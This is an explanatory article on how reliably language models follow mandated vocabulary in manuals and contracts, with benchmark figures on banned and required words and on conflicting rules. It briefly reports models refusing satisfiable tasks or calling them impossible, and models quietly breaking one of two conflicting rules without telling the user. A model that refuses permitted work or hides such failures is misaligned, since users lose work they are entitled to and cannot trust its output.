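# How well language models keep to mandated terminology

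## What is mandated terminology, and which documents use it?

Mandated terminology is vocabulary that a standard, a client or an earlier clause of the same contract imposes on a writer. The writer must use some words, avoid others, and use some in a sense that differs from the everyday one. Aircraft manuals, contracts and legislation all use mandated terminology to some degree. People now also use large language models to write and read such documents. These programs generate text by predicting what comes next, and they learned their vocabulary from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, which isn't bound by a particular manual's rules.

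The rules exist because inconsistent terms can mislead readers. A mechanic who reads "isolation valve" in one step and "shut-off valve" two steps later may look for a second valve. If one term has two senses, the mechanic has to guess which applies. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), written for people who draft EU law, requires a single term for each concept and doesn't allow that term to be used for any other concept. It also puts clarity ahead of style and advises against synonyms.

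In aviation, the main concern is readers with limited English. About 80% of maintenance technicians worldwide are not native English speakers, according to *The case of English for aviation maintenance*, a study of commercial aircraft manuals. AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007) repeats a story that the International Civil Aviation Organization told but called anecdotal. A service bulletin "proscribed" (forbade) a procedure, and a technician took the word for "prescribed" and carried the procedure out. The magazine also describes a Japanese operator that flew an airplane for five days without batteries in an auxiliary system for the emergency exit doors. The mechanic who should have checked for them had reportedly misread the English manual.

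### Simplified Technical English

The best-known response is ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE), a controlled natural language. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2014) defines a controlled natural language as a deliberately constructed language that is based on one natural language and restricts its words, grammar or meanings, but that speakers of the original can still understand. Kuhn counted 100 such languages based on English alone.

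STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, by the group that maintains STE, dates the project to 1979. European airlines were then receiving manuals in American English from Boeing, in British English from Hawker Siddeley, and in non-native English from Fokker and Aeritalia. The airlines complained and asked the manufacturers to look into a shared controlled language. A working group formed in 1983, and the first release followed in 1986. ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard, says that the main specification for technical publications in commercial aviation began requiring STE that year, and that aviation authorities in Europe, the United States and China require it in directives on keeping aircraft airworthy.

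The standard consists of 53 writing rules and a dictionary. The rules are grouped into nine sections and cover word choice, grammar, sentence structure and style. The dictionary lists roughly 900 approved words, each generally with one meaning and one part of speech, and roughly 1,200 unapproved words with suggested alternatives.

Where English has several synonyms, the dictionary usually approves only one. It allows "start" but not "begin", "commence", "initiate" or "originate". The approved words often have narrower meanings than in ordinary English. "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so it can describe a part but not a pressure. "Check" is only a noun, so "do a check" is allowed but "check the lights" is not. "About" means "concerned with", not "approximately". AeroSafety World explains that "Turn off the power" breaks the rules because "turn" covers only moving something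 around its axis. The approved version is "Stop the power supply."

The standard's nine hundred general words don't cover the parts of an aircraft, so writers may add technical nouns and technical verbs from their own company or field, provided these fit the standard's subject categories. They may use an otherwise unapproved word as part of such a term. A Boeing researcher told AeroSafety World that the full vocabulary could then include "thousands and thousands of words", with much left to each company's judgment. The published dictionary is therefore incomplete, because part of the permitted vocabulary is in company glossaries and engineering drawings.

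The dictionary also changes. *Lexical Management in a Controlled Dictionary* (Zambrini and Chiarello, 2026) followed the entries from A to C through thirteen editions and found no substantial change in about 65–75% of them. But "activate", unapproved since 1986, was approved in the current edition, Issue 9 of January 2025. *ASD-STE100 Issue 9* (Zambrini) reports that this edition updated 555 dictionary entries and refined 31 of the 53 rules but added no new rules. A writer working from memory of an older edition will therefore get some words wrong.

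### Does it help readers?

Controlled language improves comprehension somewhat, and helps some readers more than others. *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), the first test on working technicians, measured how well 175 of them understood easy and difficult job cards written with and without the controlled language. Comprehension was significantly better with it, particularly on the difficult cards and among non-native speakers.

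Later results are less consistent. Stewart's *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (1998) tested 41 non-native speakers training as electronics technicians and found no significant overall difference, though the trend favoured the controlled version and weaker readers seemed to gain more. With 41 people split into two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Sample size is less likely to explain the results of a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described in AeroSafety World. It covered 941 maintenance staff in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States, and combined surveys with comprehension tests. To the researchers' surprise, STE had "no consistent effect" on language errors among non-native speakers outside the United States, although earlier work had shown a benefit for non-native speakers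 inside it. Only translation into the reader's own language helped consistently, and it helped just as much when the technical terms stayed in English.

The evidence supports better comprehension of difficult texts in some settings, but it does not establish a general reduction in maintenance accidents. The texts with controlled vocabulary also had shorter sentences and simpler grammar, so the studies cannot show how much of any benefit came from the vocabulary. The closest evidence on vocabulary alone comes from the FAA study, where maintenance staff named consistent terminology across documents among the things that most often prevent language errors. This reflects their experience rather than a measured effect.

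### Defined terms in contracts

Contracts are more at risk from readers with a motive to find a second meaning than from readers with poor English. Drafters guard against this with defined terms, which are words given a specific meaning in that contract and usually capitalized. *Illegitimate Rules of Construction*, from the law firm Nutter, notes that nobody needs to argue over what a defined term means wherever it appears, but that the undefined words that make up most of a contract may well change meaning from one clause to another.

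Capitalization can decide a legal dispute. Gowling WLG, another law firm, describes a 2017 English case, *GB Building Solutions v SFS Fire Services*, about a flood at an office development in Manchester. The main contractor could claim against the sprinkler subcontractor only if the flood came after a "Terminal Date", which the subcontract tied to "practical completion" of the subcontract works. Elsewhere, the documents defined "Practical Completion", with capitals, as the issue of a certificate under the main contract. The subcontractor argued that this definition covered both spellings. The judge held that the phrase without capitals kept its ordinary meaning, so the flood came after the Terminal Date and the subcontractor was open to the claim. A person or machine that treats the two spellings as the same would get the liability wrong.

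Adams Drafting's *Why It's Important to Police Your Defined Terms* describes a similar ruling by a Florida court. A loan agreement used "Special Purpose Entity", and a related guaranty used "Single Purpose Entity". The lender attributed the difference to a typographic error. The court held that the parties had meant two different things, even though, according to one of the blog's correspondents, people in commercial real estate use the phrases interchangeably.

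Courts do not always read contracts so strictly. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, reports that Ontario's appeal court called the presumption of consistent expression a weak one and gave two differently worded provisions the same meaning. Inconsistent wording is still risky, because a drafter cannot know in advance how strictly a court will read the contract.

### Four kinds of rule

Both cases mix several kinds of rule, and a language model may follow one kind while breaking another. For example, an invented procedure for servicing a pump has rules for both naming and meaning. The valve between the pump and its supply line must be called the "isolation valve", not the "shut-off valve", and "isolate" is defined as closing that valve and locking it. The word "WARNING" must also appear in the text because the pump casing holds hot liquid.

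| Kind of rule | In the pump procedure | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Banned word: a word the text may not contain | "shut-off valve" | "Close the isolation valve (the shut-off valve)." |
| Required word: a word the text must contain | "WARNING" | A complete procedure in which "WARNING" never appears |
| Prescribed term: the one approved name for a thing | "isolation valve" | "Close the block valve." |
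| Stipulated definition: a meaning fixed for this document | "isolate" = close the valve and lock it | "Isolate the pump: close the isolation valve, then open the casing." |

A banned word is the easiest to check for, because a simple search finds it. Checking for a required word means looking at the whole text, since no single sentence can show that the word is missing. A prescribed term differs from both because it applies only where the text mentions the thing it names, and it excludes every other name, including ones nobody thought to list. For example, if the prescribed term is "shut-off valve", then "block valve", "stop valve" and "cut-off valve" all break the rule.

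The stipulated definition is the hardest to check and probably the most dangerous to break. The last violation uses only permitted words but omits the lock, so a mechanic who follows it opens the casing behind a valve that a colleague can reopen. Even when the text is correct, a reader can make the same mistake by taking "isolate" in its looser everyday sense and thinking that a closed but unlocked valve is enough.

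STE has all four kinds: unapproved words, approved meanings, a rule against using different technical nouns for the same thing, and a rule that safety instructions must carry a word such as "WARNING" to show the level of risk. Its dictionary lists alternatives beside the unapproved words, but Zambrini and Chiarello describe these as guidance, so a writer who avoids "commence" does not have to use the listed replacement.

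According to *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, TechScribe's checking program finds unapproved words by itself. It catches a second name for the same thing only if the user has already entered the wrong name. The program can help with meaning, but it cannot make sure that a writer has used an approved word correctly.

Terminology drift is a model's return to words or meanings other than the mandated ones. A model drifts if it writes "isolation valve" in the first six steps and "shut-off valve" in the seventh, or if it begins to use "isolate" for merely closing the valve. Human writers also depart from mandated terms. Kuhn reports that the machinery maker Caterpillar introduced a controlled English of 800 to 1,000 words in 1971 and dropped it in 1982, partly because the company could not enforce its guidelines in its writers' documents. When AeroSafety World asked the chairman of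 the STE maintenance group how correctly manufacturers applied the standard, he answered that it was difficult to say. The group has since set out its position on language models in *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. "Valve" may be a single token, while "shut-off" may be three: "shut", "-" and "off". A ban on "shut-off valve" therefore has to apply to the whole sequence of tokens, because "shut" is acceptable in other phrases, such as "shut the door".

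Before producing each new token, the model processes the prompt (the instructions and any documents that the user or developer supplies) and everything it has already written. It does this in a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position separately. Attention lets a rule at the top of the prompt affect a word three thousand tokens later. The feed-forward parts seem to hold much of what the model learned in training, such as the habit of following "shut-off" with "valve".

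At the end the model has a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or by always taking the likeliest, and the process starts again.

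A language model is first trained on raw text and learns the patterns of word use in that text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to carry out requests, largely through examples of requests with good responses. This tuning adjusts the same internal numbers as the first training and does not add a separate component to check the output against a list of forbidden words.

A written rule therefore affects the output only by changing the logits. Suppose the pump procedure has reached the words "Close the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three tokens can follow. All the numbers are invented.

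| Next token | Logit without the rules | Probability | Logit with the rules in the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shut" | 3 | 67% | −1 | 0.6% |
| "isolation" | 2 | 24% | 4 | 95% |
| "discharge" | 1 | 9% | 1 | 5% |

The rules have turned "shut" from the likeliest token into a rare one, but its probability cannot reach zero because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. If a long manual names the valve 200 times, with the same 0.6% risk each time, the chance of at least one slip is about 72%. This figure is only a rough guide because it treats the mentions as independent, whereas each "isolation valve" already on the page tends to make the next one likelier. Always choosing the likeliest token would prevent these chance slips, but the ban would still fail wherever "shut" kept the highest logit despite the rules. Excluding a token outright requires software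 to set its logit to minus infinity during generation, a technique known as constrained decoding.

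## How often do models break rules about words?

### What counts as a violation

A failure rate depends on how the test detects failures. Exact matching searches the text for a word as the rule spells it. A looser method also accepts inflected forms, so "valves" counts as "valve" and "isolating" as "isolate". Other tests use a second language model, called a model judge, to assess whether the text follows the rule.

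These methods give different results on ordinary sentences. In the invented pump procedure, "shut-off valve" is banned and "isolation valve" is prescribed. The last column assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Text in the output | Rule | Exact matching | Inflected forms | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the shut-off valve." | No "shut-off valve" | Violation | Violation | Violation |
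| "Close both shut-off valves." | No "shut-off valve" | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| "Close the shutoff valve." | No "shut-off valve" | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| "Close both isolation valves." | Must contain "isolation valve" | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| "Note: I did not write 'shut-off valve'." | No "shut-off valve" | Violation | Violation | Depends on the judge's instructions |

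Exact matching here means matching whole words, so it misses a term's plural. Searching for the string of characters would find the plural, but it would also find a banned "check" inside "checklist". Whole-word matching can therefore undercount violations of bans and overcount violations of rules that require a word, so rates for the two kinds of rule are not strictly comparable, even within the same test.

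A language model acting as a judge can catch spellings and synonyms that nobody thought to list, but it also makes errors. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 250 responses with those of two people. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, while their agreement with each other was 0.94. Those verdicts concerned matters such as tone and clarity, and the team checked its keyword rules with ordinary code. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) avoids judges because they are language models too, and may falter on the same prompts where the model being tested fails most, those with many rules.

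The last row of the table shows a failure that occurs in practice. A model can keep a ban throughout a text and then break it by restating it. In an audit of an early version of the benchmark, Vasileva found essays that avoided the letter "j" but ended with a note saying so, which contained a "j". Across all types of rule, such notes accounted for 3,721 of 55,962 recorded failures, or about 7%. Software can remove the note if the model marks off the final text with tags, but a note that is left in puts the forbidden name in the mechanic's manual.

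Tests also differ in whether they score each rule separately (single checks) or require an output to follow every rule (joint success). A procedure that follows seven of its eight rules scores 88% on single checks and zero on joint success. Single checks generally give higher scores, and a headline score may be either kind.

### One rule at a time

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the test that made program-checked rules standard, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of rule, such as including a keyword or ending an email with a fixed sentence. It measures the share of individual rules followed and the share of prompts in which every rule is followed. Each measure has a strict version and a loose one that allows extras such as an opening pleasantry. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models,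 gives strict scores for the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which followed 83.7% of the individual rules and followed every rule in 77.1% of the prompts. By October 2026 the top score on LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, a tracker of published results, was 96.8, though the tracker does not record who ran the test or how.

A high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model keeps to mandated terminology. IFEval prompts contain about 1.5 rules on average, and many of those rules concern length, capitals or layout. Vasileva also cites research from 2025 showing that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 rule types, so part of the rise in scores may come from overfitting.

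Rules about words were already among the easier ones for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested it on one rule at a time. The model included required keywords in 98% of cases and avoided forbidden ones in 95%, but wrote the required number of sentences in only 73%.

Purpura and colleagues give the most detailed comparison between models. In their benchmark, a model writes a marketing email, product review, FAQ entry or internal memo about one of eight products, following 1 to 20 rules from a pool of 21. One rule lists keywords to use and another lists keywords to avoid. In November 2025, the team ran 4,000 prompts through seven models, all of which are now old.

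| Model | Avoided the banned keywords | Used the required keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 91.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, the two models without downloadable weights, almost never broke the ban, while Mixtral broke it a quarter of the time. A larger model did not always do better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version.

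The true compliance rates are probably lower than these. The scoring code passes any response that complies for at least half of the listed words, so a smartphone advertisement that used two of five banned words would pass. The figures also combine prompts that have one rule with prompts that have twenty, so they don't show how often models follow a rule given on its own.

The two keyword rules also conflicted with each other. Both drew on the same list of five words for each product, which for a smartphone included "camera" and "display". In Llama 3.3 70B, success on one rule tended to coincide with failure on the other (a correlation of −0.44). Required keywords also conflicted with a readability target in nearly all the models.

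The best figures for how newer models follow a single rule come from Vasileva (August 2026). On average, the 15 models tested obeyed the rule in 98% of cases, whether it banned a word or required certain words. They included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but also some much weaker systems, so the strongest models presumably scored very close to 100%. The rate depends on the word. Most words aren't needed in an essay on renewable energy, and banning a word that the model had no reason to write tests very little, whereas the words banned in maintenance manuals are the ones that writers like to use.

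### From one slip to a clean document

Even a small chance of error at each mention adds up when a term is repeated often, such as the name of a valve that appears 200 times in a manual. If a model uses the prescribed term with probability p at each mention, and errors are independent, the chance that all n mentions are right is p^n. The table gives this probability for a short procedure, a longer one and a small manual.

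| Rate per mention | 8 mentions | 40 mentions | 200 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 92% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

A model that uses the prescribed term in 99% of mentions will get every term right in about two-thirds of procedures with 40 prescribed terms, and one that does so in 99.9% of mentions will get every term right in 96% of them. Reaching 95% would require about 99.87% accuracy per mention, and few of the tests contain enough trials to distinguish that rate from 99%.

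In practice errors may well cluster, since a name already on the page tends to recur. In the extreme case, a model would use the wrong name throughout one document in a hundred and the right name in the rest. The average error rate would still be 1%, but 99% of the documents would have no errors, rather than 67%. Clustered errors are also easier to fix, because an editor can correct a name that is wrong everywhere with one search but could easily overlook a single slip in step 31.

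### Several rules at once

Writing a document means following many different rules at once, and a model may follow each one less reliably as the number of rules grows. Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, measures this by having models write a short essay under 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. Some rules concern vocabulary, such as including certain words or avoiding one. Others are more like puzzles, such as writing exactly 50 words or making the first letters of the sentences spell "DREAM". Software removes combinations that no text could satisfy. The results cover 15 models from eight families and 314,108 checks on satisfiable prompts.

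Averaged over all models and rule types, the share of single rules that the models kept follows a simple curve:

share kept = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

where k is the number of rules in the prompt. Each extra rule cuts the rate for every rule by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight rules, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight rules the models kept 40.7% of the single rules, but all eight in only 5.7% of responses. By twelve rules, joint success was 1.4%.

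These averages cover very unequal models. The next table gives six of them, with rates pooled over prompts of every length.

| Model | Single rules kept | Joint success | Number of rules at which joint success first falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
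| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

With eight rules in a prompt, GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of the individual rules, about twice the average. By the time prompts had three rules, 12 of the 15 models were following all of them less than half the time.

#### Why the averages don't multiply

The pooled figures are puzzling. Vasileva reports that failures within a response are nearly independent, with an average correlation of only 0.067 between two rules failing together. Independent failures at a rate of 40.7% per rule should make the chance of following all eight rules 0.407^8, or less than 0.1%. The measured figure is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

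Much of the gap comes from averaging the models' rates before raising them to the eighth power. Suppose one model follows a single rule 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their average is 50%, and 0.5^8 is 0.4%. But the first model follows all eight rules 43% of the time and the second almost never, so their average joint success rate is about 22%. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, much closer to the measured value.

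The remainder probably comes from unequal rules and from responses that failed as a whole. Models may often succeed on a prompt with eight easy rules but hardly ever on one that requires an exact character count. The effect of unequal rules appears even within a single model's results. GPT-5.5 kept 85.8% of single rules in prompts with six, which would imply 40% joint success if the rules were equally hard and failures independent, yet it managed at least 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's joint success is almost as high as its single-rule rate because its responses tended to pass or fail completely, and the failures were often due to missing tags around the final answer. The compounding formula therefore needs a particular model's rate on the rules in question, not a published average.

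#### Rules about vocabulary hold up better

One result favours using models for terminology. With each added rule, compliance with rules about which letters and words may appear fell by 3.6% of its starting rate, about half the 7.3% drop for rules about structure, such as counts of sentences or paragraphs. Vasileva attributes the difference to structural rules requiring the model to keep track of something throughout the text, whereas including a word is a single decision.

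Models followed the rules closest to terminology even more often. They obeyed a ban on a word in 98% of cases when it was the only rule, and in 90% across prompts of all lengths. For rules requiring certain words, compliance fell from 98% to 80%. For the rule setting an exact number of sentences, it fell from 100% to 54%.

Models' higher scores for avoiding banned words than for using required ones may be partly an artefact. A response that breaks off early or refuses the task contains neither the banned word nor the required one, so it passes the ban and fails the requirement. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts.

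A failure count can leave out a lot of detail, as the results for a ban on a single letter show. The 15 models kept this rule only about half the time. It is far harder than a ban on a word because models process tokens rather than letters. Vasileva sorted all 5,267 failures by where the forbidden letter appeared.

| Model | Failures | In the essay itself | In a restatement of the rule | In a refusal | Other |
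|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 3 | 56 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 0 | 397 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 30 | 3 | 29 |
| All 15 models | 5,267 | 4,022 | 210 | 989 | 46 |

GPT-5.4 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B have similar totals but failed differently. GPT-5.4 Pro mostly declared the task impossible, and its explanation contained the forbidden letter. Llama always attempted the essay but let the letter slip in. For a publisher of manuals, a slip is worse than a refusal because a wrong word in a finished procedure is harder to notice. About 71% of the slips came in the first fifth of the text, so they don't seem to come from losing track of the rule as the essay goes on.

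#### How far to trust the ceiling

Vasileva concludes that models stop following rules reliably when given more than five or six at once. That is too pessimistic for terminology, because most of the 36 rule types have nothing to do with word choice and some are hard for people.

The test conditions also lowered some models' results. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per response, including any written reasoning. With 16,384 tokens instead, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second. In a separate trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five rules instead of three when it had a larger token limit.

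Other remedies helped less. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it correct its own draft, or taking the best of five attempts, led it to follow one or two more rules. Five attempts gave only about two-fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have given, because a model tended to fail the same prompt each time. Rerunning a prompt is therefore a poor safeguard against a term that the model habitually gets wrong.

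### Hundreds of required words

A real glossary may contain hundreds of entries. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 listed words, such as "customer" and "logistics". When the list had all 500 words, the best of 20 leading models in July 2025 included 68% of them. The models also tended to favour instructions near the top of the list.

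That result is out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reproduces the 2025 curves for three of the original models and reports that newer models included all 500 words, so the company built a vocabulary of 10,000 to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and sometimes refused because combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter. Beyond 5,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and produce little or no report.

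Arize infers that prompts can now hold around 2,000 instructions, but its data support a narrower claim, because each word had to appear only once, anywhere in a report whose content the model could choose to suit the list. A prescribed term has to appear every time the text mentions the thing it names, and the model must recognise those occasions itself. Research on translation with glossaries tests something closer to this. The 99% is also a rate for single words. On a list of 5,000, it leaves about 50 missing, so a report that kept every rule would be rare. The sample is also limited, since the whole project made 92 calls to GPT-5.5.

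In July, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured joint success directly and found much lower rates. The prompts asked for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules covered layout and wording, such as the number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence, and each of the others required or banned a word. Each figure below is based on 160 essays.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
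|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No model produced a single essay that kept every rule when given 120 or 160 rules. Full compliance fell partly because each added rule is another chance to fail, but the rules also became harder to keep. If all rules were equally hard and failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of fully compliant essays would imply that it kept each rule 99.4% of the time with ten rules, 98.6% with twenty and 96.5% with forty. If the per-rule rate had stayed at 99.4%, about 77% of its essays would have kept all forty rules.

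The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Eliav did not test GPT-5.5, and 80 rules about words are much harder to follow in a short essay of fixed length than in a report that can get longer. Nobody seems to have tested whether the strongest models can follow every rule in a long list of banned and required words while writing a text of realistic length, which is what following a manual requires.

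The layout of the prompt made little consistent difference. Eliav wrote the rules as a formatted list, plain text, prose or a table, and no format worked best across models. Format did matter for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay when given 40 or more rules as prose or a table. Moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and left the fifth unchanged.

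Evidence on the order of rules is just as mixed. In Purpura and colleagues' tests, the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed the first rules on the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini did better with later ones. Vasileva shuffled the order and found almost no effect with up to twelve rules. Putting the most important term first may help with a given model, but the only way to find out is to test that model.

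### Rules that contradict each other

Long lists of rules can contain contradictions. A customer's glossary may require "shut-off valve" because the pump's label uses it, while the manufacturer's style guide bans the name. No output can follow both rules, so it matters which one the model breaks and whether the user finds out.

Vasileva included 444 prompts with rules that could not all be followed, to see which rule models would break. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, all 15 models met the requirement in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 7%. But when one rule forbade digits and another required numbers to be written in digits, models obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and hardly ever met the requirement.

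Models seldom report such a contradiction unprompted, even though many can find it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting rules to 100 writing tasks and first asked models directly whether each set of instructions contained a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. GPT-4o did better when two keyword rules clashed (91.3%) than when a keyword rule clashed with a required phrase (75.1%). The second kind of clash is more likely in a glossary with many multi-word terms.

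He and colleagues then gave the models the same kind of instructions in the form of ordinary writing tasks. When the instructions contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, in 45% of cases, usually by asking which rule to follow. Both models have successors that may behave better. With models like these, though, a company that merged two glossaries without checking them would usually get a fluent manual that broke one of two conflicting rules, with no sign of which.

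## Why do models use words they were told to avoid?

A written ban has to overcome tendencies the model learned in training. Some come from the raw text it was first trained on, where "shut-off valve" may be more common than "isolation valve". Others come from preference training, which usually follows instruction tuning. People or a scoring model, called a reward model, compare alternative responses, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A word that tends to earn slightly higher scores can become much more frequent.

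### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the source of one such habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one had a prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains some of this difference, but training contributed too. OpenAI had trained the personality with a special reward, and an audit compared the reward's scores for responses to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". Responses with either word tended to score higher in 76.2% of the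 datasets.

The habit then spread beyond the personality. OpenAI applied the reward only alongside the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words became more frequent without it too, by nearly the same proportion. Developers train models partly on text that models wrote, which probably reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI does not estimate how much of the increase came from this reuse.

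OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a ban to the GPT-5.5 prompt for Codex, its coding agent. The prompt forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

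OpenAI gives no figures on how well the ban works, and the habit is hard to test for. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of attempts that never produced the word in basic single-turn chats. A word that appears in only a small share of conversations can still be noticeable across millions of them, so a company that tests for its banned words with a few dozen prompts may not see any.

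A word can be frequent and still appropriate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) uses "verbal tic" only for recurring expressions that have little to do with what the text needs at that point, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Terminology rules are stricter, because a manual that bans "shut-off valve" bans it even where it is the most natural name.

### "Delve" and other favourites

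The goblins came from one unusual reward, but ordinary training also changes a model's vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores", that had surged in scientific abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in the abstracts it wrote. They found no sign that the words were this common in likely training texts or in any regional variety of English, which suggested that the overuse arose in the later stages of training.

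*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. The Base version had learned only from raw text, while the Instruct version had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. Each version received the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and continued them.

| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct |
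|---|---|---|
| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| "underscore" (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| "necessitate" | 0.6 | 9.6 |

The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human scientists did. This is good evidence that something after pretraining caused the overuse.

It is less certain whether human raters were responsible. Juzek and Ward asked 400 people to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the favoured words they contained. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to twenty. A second analysis allows for differences between people and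 between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 55%, so the raters may have had no preference.

Tests of reward models give clearer results, though for phrases rather than single words. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Three of five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties, even where the context didn't call for a contrast. A fourth had a weaker preference, and the fifth preferred the other order. In models with downloadable weights, fine-tuning on example responses and preference training both tended to increase the use of "not X, but Y". This result suggests that Juzek and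 Ward may have been too quick to assume that instruction tuning was an unlikely cause of word overuse.

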